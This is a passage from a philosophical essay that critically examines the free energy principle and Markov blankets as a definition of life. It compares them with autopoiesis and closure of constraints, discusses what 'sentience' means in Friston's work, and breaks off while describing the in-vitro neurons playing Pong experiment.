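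Nave's other main claim is that organisms change in ways that no fixed list of states or equations could cover. According to the free energy principle, as she reads it, a living system survives by continuing to show the same most likely pattern of activity. She thinks this treats organisms as machines from the outset, because it assumes that a thing is a set of unchanging parts governed by unchanging rules. The principle's supporters sometimes conclude from its generality that organisms and machines don't differ in kind. Nave thinks the principle is so general because it can't describe the instability that makes organisms different. She prefers to define life by constraint closure, in which the structures that channel an organism's processes depend on those processes to maintain them.

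Her argument from turnover doesn't show that organisms lack steady states, since the bath has one even though new water keeps replacing the old. A cell's parts depend on its activity, which is a further reason to think a steady state isn't *enough* for life. Only the claim about unpredictable change challenges the idea that a steady state is *necessary*.

The contrast with machines also has exceptions. An embryo frozen in liquid nitrogen has practically no metabolism, yet it can keep its structure for years and develop normally after thawing, much as the control centre can restart after a blackout. Frozen embryos are also a problem for Friston's condition. No flow of energy or matter maintains a frozen embryo, and it isn't at equilibrium either, because the cold stops it from getting there. If a frozen embryo is alive, then something can be alive without being in a nonequilibrium steady state.

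The book's publisher quotes favourable reviews. One in *Perception* called it a "timely and incisive critical assessment", and one in *History and Philosophy of the Life Sciences* recommended it for understanding the limits of reducing biology to physics. Paul Middlebrooks, who interviewed Nave for Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), said that many readers had felt free to stop worrying about the free energy principle. She replied that nobody had confronted her angrily yet, but that she also knew which places to avoid. She granted that regulation is an important part of life, because an organism has to keep some things stable in order to change others. She also did not object to much of the work that uses the principle's methods to model control as inference. Her view leaves a good deal of room for steady states in biology, but not as a definition of life.

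### Wandering and slowly changing attractors

Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020) argue in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* that a single attractor can describe even a creature whose life has distinct stages or includes metamorphosis, because a system can linger in one region of its attractor before moving to another. On this view, a person is always on their attractor, in a state that is more or less likely for the kind of thing they are.

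This works well for changes that recur, but it doesn't work for changes that happen once. A researcher could record someone's sleep for a month, estimate how much time they spend in each stage, and check whether the next month matches. Friston and colleagues say that the system's average flow repairs its excursions, but a butterfly never turns back into a caterpillar. If a creature can never be off its attractor, no observation of it could count against its having one. The claim becomes testable only if someone specifies the attractor before the creature changes.

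Friston and colleagues add that the attractor and the blanket may themselves change slowly, which is easier to test. Suppose that a variable x is always pulled towards a centre that moves at speed v:

dx/dt = −k(x − vt) + noise

On average, x lags the moving centre by v/k. If this lag is small compared with the usual spread of x, the system is nearly in a steady state at every moment, even though it never stops changing. A child's temperature usually recovers from a hot bath within hours, whereas the child grows over years, so a doctor can treat the child's temperature as steady. We can find out when this approximation fails by measuring how fast the system recovers and how fast it changes. It probably fails for much of a pupa's body, because many of the caterpillar's tissues break down and so have no old pattern to return to.

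They also suggest that slow change might require the mathematics of wandering sets, which are sets of states that a system leaves and eventually stops re-entering. A steady-state density excludes these states, so this suggestion means giving up a single steady state for a whole life. That leaves the weaker condition that an active organism keeps some of its variables within limits some of the time. This is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish organisms from central heating systems, which also meet the condition.

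### Boundaries that move

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, reply to the objection about turnover by arguing that a flame does have a Markov blanket. They say critics wrongly assumed that a blanket has to stay still or consist of the same matter. In a burning fuse, for example, the boundary can be wherever the temperature reaches the ignition point. This boundary moves along the fuse, so it consists of different bits of fuse at different times.

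They wrote an algorithm to find such boundaries. At each moment it labels every observed element as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. An element can change its label, but it can't go from object to environment without passing through the boundary. The algorithm also looks for a small set of variables with simple dynamics that accounts for the observations.

In one test, the algorithm received the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along simulated fuses. Its best solution labelled the flame as the object, with a boundary at the front and back of the burning zone. When a flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but scored worse. In the best solution, the variable for the object's interior tracked the heat released, while the variable for the environment tracked the flame's position.

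This answers the objection about turnover well, because a slime mould can keep its Markov blanket while replacing its membrane. But it also means that the blanket no longer excludes the candle flame, as Friston needed it to.

Beck and Ramstead admit that there were already too many blankets, since even a single microscopic element has one at any instant, and that letting these boundaries move adds vastly more. They therefore prefer the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. In their view, a good label is useful for prediction and has no special metaphysical significance. That is sensible for modelling a fuse, but a definition of life shouldn't depend on which description is simplest.

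Their simulated cell shows how this can split one developing organism into several objects. A random soup of particles gathers into a body with a nucleus and a simple membrane, which later grows rotating arms. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and found five. It counted the early and later membranes as different objects, and did the same with the loose nucleus and the tighter one that followed. A biologist would say that one cell had developed. A method like this might well count a caterpillar and the adult insect it becomes as different objects too.

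The method could keep the condition testable, but these experiments don't yet test it. The algorithm assumes that its variables have blanket structure and then looks for the best labels, so its success can't show that the assumption was right. To test the assumption, a researcher could fit a second model that lets inside and outside interact directly, and see which model predicts new data better. But Beck and Ramstead say their present version is unreliable for prediction, partly because it treats the dynamics as linear.

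### A whole life as a path

The path-based version of the theory can account for metamorphosis, because egg, caterpillar, pupa and butterfly can all belong to one likely path. But the probabilities are hard to determine, because an insect lives only once and its own life can't show which paths are typical for it. A biologist has to estimate them from other insects, and the estimates will depend on whether those include starved caterpillars, caterpillars with parasites or members of closely related species.

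Once a biologist has made that choice, the theory can be tested. Children who fall behind in growth during an illness often grow unusually fast afterwards and approach their earlier growth curve. This looks like a return to a path, and a researcher could predict it from the growth of other children. That prediction could be wrong, unlike the claim that each child follows whatever path is likely for that child.

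However, a likely path need not be one of self-preservation. Pacific salmon stop eating when they swim upriver to breed, and die soon after spawning. A salmon that follows this typical path does nothing to stay alive at the end. The path-based theory describes this well, but it no longer links being in likely states to surviving, and that link made the steady state look like an account of life.

In her Brain Inspired interview, Nave complains more broadly that recent versions of the theory let a theorist redescribe whatever an organism does, after the fact, as following some unchanging principle. Like the charge of triviality, this is fair only when the theorist chooses the variables, timescale and probabilities after seeing what happened, and a model of sleep or growth could fix them in advance. Colombo and Wright note in *First principles in the life sciences* that writers have variously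 called the free energy principle a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. Whatever the principle's status, the claim that every living thing is in a steady state is factual, and its supporters have to say what would refute it.

### Evolution and fitness

In *Life, mind, agency*, Veit and Browning (2022) argue that perhaps the greatest problem for the free energy principle, as a theory uniting life and mind, is its neglect of evolution. They argue that its supporters have no convincing account of how minimising free energy relates to an organism's fitness, roughly its expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Salmon also illustrate this objection. A salmon that stayed at sea might live longer but would leave no descendants, so natural selection favours salmon that swim upriver to breed and die.

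The best answer available to supporters starts from a real mathematical parallel between selection and Bayesian inference. If variant i makes up a share pᵢ of a population and its members leave an average of wᵢ offspring, its share in the next generation is

pᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of offspring across the whole population. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the old share as the prior probability and the number of offspring as the likelihood. If two equally common variants leave averages of two and three offspring, their shares become 40 and 60 per cent. Two equally probable hypotheses would end up with the same probabilities if the evidence favoured one of them by three to two. A theorist can therefore describe evolution as inference about which variants suit the environment.

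But this inference concerns a population, whereas the free energy principle was supposed to explain how an individual maintains itself. To connect the two, a theorist would have to show that individuals with lower free energy leave more offspring, and nothing in the derivation implies this. The theorist could guarantee this connection by defining an animal's likely states as the ones that lead to breeding, but then fitness would determine what counts as low free energy, so free energy couldn't explain fitness.

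A supporter would do better to use natural selection to explain why there are salmon with these habits, and the free energy principle to describe how one salmon keeps to them. This division is reasonable, since biologists already separate the history of a trait from the way it operates. But the principle then takes an organism's usual states as given, and these are among the main things a theory of life should explain. Those states also change over generations as new variants spread, so even a lineage of butterflies has a steady state only until it evolves.

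## Is self-production a better definition of life?

Defining life by a steady state and a boundary leaves out the most distinctive thing a cell does, which is to make its own parts. Some biologists and philosophers have based a rival account of life on this ability. It is easy to confuse with two other abilities that are also called self-maintenance.

### Three kinds of self-maintenance

A thermostat returns a room to a set temperature. The convection rolls in a pan of heated liquid keep their pattern by dissipating energy. A cell produces its own enzymes and membrane. These systems differ in what happens after their energy runs out. The thermostat works again when the power returns. The rolls vanish, but the liquid remains, and new rolls form when it is reheated. Food can't revive a cell that has starved for too long, because it has lost the machinery needed to use the food.

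Friston uses "autopoietic" loosely, for systems that appear to keep their structure from dispersing. That description fits the thermostat and the rolls about as well as it fits the cell.

### Autopoiesis

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis" in the 1970s for something more specific. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which in turn continually regenerate the network and mark it off as a distinct unit in space. In a cell, metabolism makes the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that metabolism needs. If this cycle stops, the components "gradually diffuse back into a molecular soup", as Varela and his co-authors put it in a passage that Kirchhoff and colleagues quote.

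Maturana and Varela distinguished a system's organisation from its structure. The structure is the parts and their arrangement at a given time, and the organisation is the pattern of relations that makes the system the kind of thing it is. A caterpillar's structure changes almost completely as it becomes a butterfly, but at every stage its parts go on producing one another. Metamorphosis is therefore much less of a problem for this definition than for one based on a steady state. A crystal growing in a solution forms by itself, holds together and lasts, but it doesn't meet the definition because its parts don't regenerate the process that made them.

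Maturana and Varela thought that autopoiesis was both necessary and sufficient for life. Some later theorists think that it is only necessary, and that a living thing must also regulate itself when conditions threaten it.

### Closure of constraints

Autopoiesis is circular in some sense, but so is the movement of water from sea to cloud to river and back. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) object that Maturana and Varela never made clear how the cell's circularity differs from this kind. Montévil and Mossio base their own answer on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's distinction between the materials a process transforms and whatever brings the transformation about.

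Suppose a process turns A into B. A structure C is a constraint on that process, over a given timescale, if it meets two conditions:

- C makes a difference to how A becomes B.
- The features of C that make this difference are the same after the process as before it.

An enzyme meets both conditions. It speeds up a reaction that might otherwise take centuries, and although it binds to other molecules during the reaction, it returns to its original form by the end. Blood vessels also meet them, since they channel oxygen to the body's cells without changing shape during one circuit of the blood. Fuel is not a constraint on the reaction that burns it, because the reaction consumes it. When a heart beats, its muscle cells use up chemical energy, but the arrangement of fibres and chambers that turns this energy into moving blood remains, so only the arrangement is a constraint.

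Enzymes and blood vessels do wear out over longer periods and need to be repaired or replaced. One constraint depends on another if the second guides a process that produces the features the first needs to function. Enzymes depend in this way on ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. Many constraints don't depend on anything they affect. A slope, for example, guides a rolling ball, but the ball doesn't maintain the slope.

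A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member, each has another member that depends on it, and the set can't be split into two closed sets. "Directly" means that no later step in production comes between the two. Montévil and Mossio require direct dependence to exclude looser partnerships, such as a group in which some people hunt and others cook. The hunters help to keep the cooks alive, but other processes come between the hunt and its effect on the cooks.

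### A cycle of three constraints

A highly simplified bacterium shows how closure works. Its ribosomes join amino acids into an enzyme. The enzyme turns raw materials into membrane. The membrane stops the loose parts of new ribosomes from drifting away before they can assemble. With some illustrative times, the cycle looks like this:

| Constraint | Time it takes to act | Maintained by | Time that takes |
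|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | 60 seconds | Membrane | 120 seconds |
| Enzyme | 1 second | Ribosomes | 60 seconds |
| Membrane | 120 seconds | Enzyme | 1 second |

The same three times appear in both columns because each constraint acts by maintaining another. So unless all the times are equal, some constraints must act faster than the processes that maintain them, and others more slowly. Montévil and Mossio conclude that closure always spans several timescales.

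Now let r, e and m be the amounts of ribosome, enzyme and membrane, as fractions of their normal levels. If all three wear out at the same rate, and the unit of time is their average lifetime, then

dr/dt = m − r

de/dt = r − e

dm/dt = e − m

The positive terms represent production and the negative terms represent decay. When all three amounts are 1, production balances decay. Suppose a poison then stops the ribosomes from working for five lifetimes. The enzyme falls to 0.7 per cent of its normal level, the membrane to 4 per cent and the ribosomes to 12 per cent. If the poison then washes out, all three settle at about 6 per cent and stay there, although a real cell would have burst long before.

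This cycle also shows that self-production differs from returning to a set point. If someone removes half the ribosomes, all three amounts settle at 83 per cent of normal, so the cycle keeps producing itself but doesn't return to its old level. Self-production also doesn't require a steady state. If every production rate were 10 per cent higher, the amounts would grow exponentially, as they do in a culture of dividing cells.

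The same equations describe the water cycle if r is the water in the sea, e is the water in clouds, m is the water in rivers, and water spends the same average time in each. The sea gains m from the rivers and loses r by evaporation, the clouds gain r and lose e as rain, and the rivers gain e and lose m to the sea. But the water that the sea loses is the same water that the clouds gain, whereas ribosomes don't turn into enzyme. Montévil and Mossio exclude the water cycle because its parts turn into one another, while the constraints on it, such as the ground and the sun, come from outside.

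An experiment would distinguish a self-producing system from a water cycle. If a film of oil stopped all evaporation, the water would collect in the sea, and the cycle would recover fully once the film was gone. Poisoning a cell's ribosomes would make everything in the cell dwindle, including the ribosomes. Random fluctuations would differ too, because every drop that leaves the sea has to join the clouds. But the average motion of the two undisturbed systems is identical, so a definition based only on average motion can't distinguish them.

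### Keeping going

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a related point in a 1953 criticism of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. He wrote that a feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest, but for an organism "to be going is its very existence". Enactive theorists, who trace mind to the activity of self-producing bodies, call this condition precariousness. Each process in a precarious network would run down without the others, as happened in the poisoned cell.

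The philosopher Mark Bickhard distinguishes minimal from recursive self-maintenance. A candle flame is minimally self-maintaining. Its heat vaporises wax and draws in fresh air, which keeps it burning, but it can't do anything else when the wax runs low. A recursively self-maintaining system can switch activities as conditions change. A bacterium keeps swimming forward while the sugar concentration around it rises, and tumbles in a new direction when it doesn't. As *A Matter of Time* explains, each activity presupposes something about the surroundings, and the presupposition can be false. A bacterium might swim towards a chemical that resembles sugar but can't feed it. Bickhard uses this to explain how an activity can be a mistake for the system itself, not just by an observer's standards.

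Recursive self-maintenance is a valuable addition to self-production but can't replace it. The control centre of Britain's electricity grid keeps itself running by calling on other power stations when one fails, but it doesn't make its own transistors. Conversely, a cell with only one way of behaving could produce itself as long as its surroundings stayed favourable.

### Mules, spores, viruses and molecules

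Mules are a difficult case for NASA's evolutionary definition of life because they are sterile. They easily meet a definition based on self-production, since a mule's heart, lungs and blood vessels maintain one another just as a horse's do.

Spores are a harder case. Some bacteria form them when food runs out, and a spore can survive for years with almost no metabolism. Its enzymes and DNA are still there but produce practically nothing, so Jonas's claim, taken literally, is false of spores. Montévil and Mossio say that closure doesn't exist at an instant, because its processes run at different speeds and some run only intermittently. A biologist has to consider a period long enough to include them all, and a period that included germination would include the whole cycle. But then whether a spore is alive today would depend on whether it germinates later. It would be better to count a spore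 as alive if it has a present capacity for closure. That capacity would have to lie in parts the spore already has, because otherwise a heap of suitable chemicals might count as alive too.

A virus particle produces nothing outside a cell, but whether a virus produces itself inside one is less obvious. In many viruses, the genes are a template for an enzyme that copies those genes. Copying uses up neither the template nor the enzyme, and each helps to produce the other, so together they seem to form a closed set. They need the host's ribosomes, but Montévil and Mossio allow a closed system to rely on external constraints, as every organism does. Autopoiesis excludes viruses more clearly, because nearly all of the network that produces a virus belongs to its host. The biologists surveyed at Lund split almost evenly over whether viruses are alive, so an unclear answer isn't a serious defect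 in a definition.

Some researchers prefer to measure how lifelike something is rather than classify it as alive or not. *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter* (Martinez-Saito, 2025) defines an entity's "lifeness" as the information needed to specify it, added up over its lifetime. This suits borderline cases, but entities that last longer score higher regardless of how they persist, so an intricately carved stone could score higher than a mayfly.

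Autocatalytic chemistry, in which molecules speed up one another's production, is the most serious test. Suppose molecule X speeds up the production of Y from raw materials in a beaker, and Y speeds up the production of X. Each is unchanged by the reaction it speeds up, but eventually breaks down and needs the other to replace it. This pair meets Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure, but hardly anyone would call it alive. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether closure is necessary and sufficient for biological systems, and say a system with closure need not be an organism.

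Autopoiesis gives a better answer about the beaker, because X and Y make no boundary. But chemists have made polymer vesicles, tiny compartments whose chemistry helps make their boundary. These vesicles grow and give rise to more compartments with some heritable variation. *A Matter of Time* excludes them because they lack semantic closure, an arrangement in which symbols help to build the machinery that interprets them. In a cell, for example, genes specify proteins the cell needs to read genes. The lack of semantic closure is a good reason to say the vesicles aren't like modern cells, but requiring semantic closure would also exclude any life that existed before genes.

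Things much larger than cells may be closed too. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) accept that symbioses and ecosystems might be, although they think closure is very unlikely outside biology. A river may be a counterexample. Its bed steers the current that builds up the banks, and the banks steer the current that scours the bed, so one could describe them as constraints that maintain each other. The philosopher Justin Garson objected in 2017 that the theory includes too much. In reply, Rider argues in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* that such criticisms mistake the purpose of the theory's deliberate abstractions, and that the theory is better understood as an effort to build models. Defenders of the free energy principle made much the same retreat when critics pointed to stones and steam engines. Closure comes closer to picking out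 living things than a blanket and a steady state do, but it doesn't yet give a sufficient condition for life.

### Is closure in the world or in the description?

Critics object that Markov blankets depend on which variables an observer chooses, and constraints may seem to have the same problem. Something is a constraint only relative to a process and a timescale. An enzyme is a constraint over a second but not over a month. ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, is fuel for the reaction it drives, but it is a constraint in the longer process that passes energy from food to that reaction, because the cell restores it each time.

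Closure is relative to a chosen timescale, but it is still objective. For example, whether an enzyme is unchanged after a reaction lasting one second is a question of fact. The conditions for closure also involve only processes, timescales and what stays the same, so closure is as much a candidate for a physical definition of life as a steady state is.

How scientists apply the idea depends on what they know. No one has a complete list of the constraints in any organism, and an incomplete list might make part of an organism look closed. Montévil and Mossio therefore advise biologists to attribute closure only to the largest closed system in the available description. This is a sensible working rule, but new discoveries can change its results without any change in the organism or in how its constraints depend on one another. Experimenters can test that dependence by blocking one constraint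 and seeing which others decay.

Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, make the stronger claim that closure is an emergent kind of causation. They argue that related parts have properties, and therefore causal powers, that don't reduce to those of the parts taken separately. Montévil and Mossio likewise say that a description without constraints would reduce an organism to a cluster of unconnected reactions, whose coordination would be virtually impossible on biological timescales. That is true of a description that leaves out the enzymes. But a physicist who tracked every atom would include the enzymes' atoms, and could predict the cell's behaviour without using the concept of a constraint. The concept is still useful, because she might otherwise overlook that the enzymes help to maintain one another, but its usefulness doesn't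 show that closure adds any causal power to those the atoms have together.

### Does the free energy principle capture autopoiesis?

Kirchhoff and colleagues think the two approaches fit together. They present the Markov blanket as a statistical version of operational closure, the enactive term for a network whose processes all depend on one another. On their account, living is a process of conserving a boundary, which is a Markov blanket. They think this resolves what Varela called an "intriguing paradox", that a living system must separate itself from its environment while remaining coupled to it. The blanket's sensory and active states keep the inside and outside statistically apart while carrying influence between them.

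This account neatly explains how something can be both separate from its surroundings and connected to them, but not how it produces itself. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that any system with a Markov blanket undergoes autopoietic self-generation. Yet they also treat the beam between two pendulum clocks as a Markov blanket, and neither clock produces the beam or its own pendulum.

In 2022 the enactive theorists Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued that autopoiesis is incompatible with the free energy principle. They argue that Friston and his colleagues confuse organisation with structure, since autopoiesis is the continual regeneration of a network, whereas the free energy literature describes a structure that persists. They say this literature assumes the Markov blanket, and that nothing needs regenerating once the system has reached its steady state. That last claim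 is too strong, because a steady state can include regeneration, as in the unpoisoned cell, where production exactly balances decay. Their objection still has force, because the derivation would be the same without any regeneration and so can't show that a system produces itself.

They also point out that cells keep themselves distinct from their surroundings in their interiors as well as at their edges. Many bacteria, for example, cut up the DNA of invading viruses after it has entered. The critics add that heat, gravity and radiation reach the inside without any sensory state to mediate them. Radiation is a better example than heat, because a warm membrane could count as a sensory state, while a gamma ray can damage a cell's DNA without leaving a trace in the membrane. The inside would then depend on the outside even when the membrane's state is known. The critics think the free energy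 principle might meet these challenges by redefining "internal" and "external".

They see a deeper conflict over the role of history. In enactive theory, an organism adapts by altering its own couplings and constraints, which changes the rules governing its behavior, whereas a steady state requires fixed rules. They argue that treating a whole life as one large steady state doesn't help, because someone who learns to drive isn't returning to a familiar routine. They call this an incompatibility, but allow that a version of the principle without a steady state might avoid it. The path-based version drops the steady state, but its description of paths doesn't include production either.

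### Closure before inference

Recent work on both sides gives Markov blankets a smaller role. Beck and Ramstead, who defend the free energy principle, write that a Markov blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning" of a system into two interacting parts. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) say that autopoiesis, self-organisation and the active maintenance of internal conditions generate an organism's boundaries, which the Markov blanket describes. Pezzulo co-wrote a textbook on active inference with Friston, so this view isn't limited to opponents of the free energy principle.

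*A Matter of Time* argues, under the heading "Closure before inference", that a biologist first identifies an organism by finding constraints that produce and maintain one another, and only then asks how to represent their dependencies as probabilities. A Markov blanket can describe how a cell's variables relate, but it can't explain why the cell has a membrane or why the membrane lasts while its molecules are replaced. On this view, active inference is still useful for modeling how some organisms cope with uncertainty.

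This order also helps explain why observers so easily interpret things as performing inference. Cyberneticians long held that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, show that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at regulation as having a model. This interpretation depends on the system already regulating successfully, so attributing a model to a cell doesn't explain how the cell came to regulate anything.

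If life is defined by self-production, however, an organism's boundary may not be the surface of its body. Virgo (2019) argues in *The necessity of extended autopoiesis* that the self-producing network is distinct from the physical body and extends beyond it. Some diving insects carry a bubble of air under water and breathe from it. The bubble channels oxygen to the insect, and the insect renews the bubble at the surface, so the bubble may well belong to the network. Even if there were a perfect Markov blanket at the insect's skin and another around the bubble, a biologist couldn't tell from the statistics which one encloses the organism, and would have to find out which parts maintain which others.

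## What does "sentience" mean in the physics of sentience?

Definitions of life based on self-production, or on a boundary and a steady state, don't include feeling. Supporters of the free energy principle nevertheless write about a physics of sentience. In a 2020 paper on the origins of consciousness, Friston and colleagues define "sentient" as "responsive to sensory impressions" and say they don't mean the capacity for subjective experience. When they call a system sentient, they mean only that it has sensory states.

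They describe this as the dictionary definition. One dictionary entry, quoted in *The Matter of Non-Avian Reptile Sentience, and Why It "Matters" to Them*, reads "responsive to or conscious of sense impressions", so they have kept only the "responsive to" part. The word comes from the Latin *sentire*, to feel, and many researchers still use it for feeling. *Neurobiological emergentism*, for example, uses it for every kind of subjective experience, while other writers reserve it for experiences that feel good or bad. *What the functions of consciousness are* points out that nobody can demonstrate feelings just by measuring behaviour that the senses trigger.

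### What counts as responsive

Friston and colleagues argue that the way a blanket divides a system makes the system's internal states "necessarily" responsive to its sensory states. By their definition, thermostats and pebbles are therefore sentient. So is a row of four beads in syrup, because a push on the outer bead reaches the inner one through the two between them.

Strictly speaking, a system can have sensory states that its internal states don't respond to. Suppose that four beads sit in syrup, each on its own spring, with nothing connecting them. If we label them external, sensory, active and internal, they obey every restriction on influence, because none of them influences any other. They also have a Markov blanket, because the internal and external beads remain independent when the states of the other two are known. But the "internal" bead doesn't respond to any of the others.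 The definition can be repaired by requiring that sensory states influence internal ones, though thermostats and pebbles will still meet it.

Sleep is a harder case. As a simplification, Friston and colleagues treat it as a period when the brain's internal states are cut off from its sensory and active states. Free energy then loses the part that depends on sensory evidence, leaving only complexity, the penalty for beliefs that differ from the prior. They suggest that a sleeping brain therefore appears to simplify its model of the world, and they connect this with dreaming. In their account, then, a dreamer's brain goes on encoding beliefs about the outside world while it isn't sentient in the weak sense.

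### Two information geometries

Friston and colleagues move from responsiveness towards the mind by using information geometry, a branch of mathematics that treats probability distributions as points and measures the distances between them. They find two such geometries in any system with a Markov blanket.

The distance between two bell curves of equal width is easy to calculate. If the curves have means m and m′ and the same variance σ², the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is (m′ − m)²/2σ². The second derivative of this divergence, 1/σ², is the metric, which converts small changes in the mean into distances. The distance between the curves is therefore

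ℓ = |m′ − m| / σ

Suppose one forecast puts the greenhouse at 18 degrees and another puts it at 20, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The distance between the forecasts is 2. If each standard deviation is 4 degrees instead, the distance is only 0.5, because the forecasts largely overlap.

The *intrinsic* geometry measures how the distribution over internal states changes with time. If we take many copies of the original three-bead row and hold every middle bead two units to the right, the inner beads settle into a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1/2. If we then move the middle beads back to their resting places and hold them there, the inner beads' average position falls from 1 towards 0 as e^(−2t), while their spread stays the same. The distribution therefore travels a total distance of 1/√(1/2), or about 1.41, and calculating this doesn't involve the outer bead. The distribution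 covers 86 per cent of the distance in the first unit of time and slows down as it approaches its new steady state.

The *extrinsic* geometry measures distances between the beliefs that average internal states encode. An average inner position of 1 encodes a bell curve for the outer bead with mean 1 and variance 1/2. An average position of 0 encodes a curve of the same width centred on 0. These beliefs are also 1.41 apart, but only because the inner and outer beads have identical springs. If the spring between the outer bead and its wall were seven times as stiff, the outer bead would stay closer to its resting position. An average inner position of 1 would then encode a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 1/8, and the two beliefs would be only 0.71 apart, although the inner beads would still travel a distance of 1.41.

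Friston and colleagues say that each geometry is ultimately reducible to the other, because there is a necessary link between them. In the bead example, that link depends on the whole row, so nobody could work out the distances between beliefs by studying the inner bead alone. This is unremarkable in a thermometer, where the meaning of a given height of mercury depends on more than the mercury, but it makes the extrinsic geometry an odd basis for feelings. A stiffer spring outside a creature could change its "beliefs" without changing anything at its boundary or inside it, and it would be strange if a toothache changed for that reason.

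The two geometries let Friston and colleagues describe physical forces that move beliefs. Multiplying surprisal by temperature and Boltzmann's constant turns it into an energy, and the slope of an energy is a force. For the beads, this force is the pull of the springs, so it can also count as evidence changing a belief about the outer bead.

They also suggest that this double description may help us understand consciousness, because calling something conscious assumes both a third-person and a first-person perspective on it. But both geometries are third-person descriptions. A theorist calculates the inner bead's "belief" from the statistics of the whole row, and nothing in the calculation gives the bead a point of view.

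### Markovian monism

Friston and colleagues call their philosophical position Markovian monism. It consists of two claims:

- Fundamentally, there is only one type of thing and one type of irreducible property.
- All systems with a Markov blanket have properties that are relevant to understanding the mind. If such a system has mental properties, it has them partly by virtue of its blanket.

The second claim concerns only systems that have mental properties, so it doesn't imply that a stone has a mind. But it is stronger than the claim that every conscious being has a blanket. Every conscious animal also has mass, but nobody thinks its mass is part of what makes it conscious. To establish the second claim, someone would have to show that the blanket contributes to consciousness. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the blanket is relevant.

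They rely on the same assumption to reject dualism, the view that mental properties exist over and above physical ones. They accept that dualism is consistent with the mathematics, but object that a dualist has to add mental properties independently of the blanket, which contradicts their second claim. They set aside panpsychism on the same grounds, because it treats mental properties as fundamental. A dualist who doesn't think that blankets explain minds has no reason to accept this objection.

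The remaining options are all forms of monism. Panprotopsychists hold that basic things have properties that are not experiences but can make up experiences when combined in the right way. Encoding a probability distribution might be such a property. Friston and colleagues doubt it, because panprotopsychists want these properties to be more than structural, and encoding a distribution seems structural.

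According to neutral monism, as Friston and colleagues apply it, reality is fundamentally neither mental nor physical, and the two geometries describe it equally well. Dual-aspect theorists instead think that one reality has a mental and a physical aspect, neither of which reduces to the other. Friston and colleagues doubt that this is a coherent reading of the two geometries, because they think each geometry can be reduced to the other. They also think either view would give single-celled organisms minds, and they count this against both.

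They have a further objection, which also applies to panprotopsychism. To support any of these views, the beliefs in the extrinsic geometry would have to be real, not just a way someone could describe the system. They think a system has to meet further conditions before anyone should take its beliefs literally.

So they prefer reductive materialism, the view that mental properties are physical properties described more abstractly. They argue that "conscious" is a vague term because some conscious systems differ only in degree from some nonconscious ones. In a conscious system, they say, the description in terms of beliefs acquires a special status because it leaves out so much detail. Neuroscientists usually take a belief to correspond to the average activity of a population of neurons, so which neurons are firing doesn't matter if the average is the same.

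Their objections to the rival views are reasonable, but leaving out detail can't be what makes conscious systems special. The air pressure in a bicycle tyre leaves out the details of far more molecules than a brain has neurons. Friston and colleagues also say that conscious systems have more, and more complex, computational properties, and they propose that models which look further into the future may be important. This is more promising, but since a thermostat has a blanket too, the complexity of the model is now what separates conscious systems from others. They concede that they can't conclusively rule out the other interpretations, and that Markovian monism is not a theory of consciousness.

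### As-if, computational and representational systems

A lectern stays where it is, so one could credit it with the belief that the best way to persist is to do nothing. Friston and colleagues use this example to warn against reading too much into the extrinsic geometry, and they distinguish three cases:

- Some systems only behave as if they were computing with probabilities.
- For others, describing them as computing helps to explain what they do.
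- For others again, it is useful to say that their internal states also represent something, which means that those states have content.

A Watt governor fits the first description, since a mechanic can explain it completely in terms of weights, hinges and steam. A pocket calculator fits the second, since someone who knows that it adds can predict what it will display without tracing its currents. A rat that takes a shortcut through a maze it has explored may fit the third if it has something like a map, because a map can be wrong about where the food is.

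These distinctions allow Friston and colleagues to say that a bacterium has "Bayesian beliefs" about the fluid around it without saying that it has a mind. But they don't say exactly where computing begins, because that would require defending an account of computation, which they leave aside. Two of the definitions also refer to what is useful to an explainer. An engineer may find it useful to describe a thermostat as computing while a physicist looking at the same thermostat doesn't, but whether a creature has a toothache shouldn't depend on who is explaining it.

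Friston and colleagues suggest that the distinctions could mark a break between life and consciousness, even if there is no sharp line between life and mind. That would let them attribute weak sentience to all living things and consciousness to only some. They would still need to argue that representing something involves experience, because a map in a rat's brain might guide the rat without giving it any experience.

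### Neurons in a dish

The weak definition reached a much wider audience through *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), which reported that neurons in a dish had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Friston was a co-author. The team took their definition of sentience from the 2020 paper, but added that the response should arise through "adaptive internal processes".

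They grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips that could stimulate the cells and record their activity. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the cells' activity in other areas of the chip moved a paddle up or down. If the paddle hit the ball, the whole culture received regular stimulation at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. If it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction. The team reasoned from the free energy principle that the neurons should act to avoid unpredictable input and so get better at hitting the ball.

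In the main experiment, they compared the first five minutes of each session with the next fifteen:

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons with no information about the ball | 42 | No |
| Chips with no cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise in software | 38 | No |

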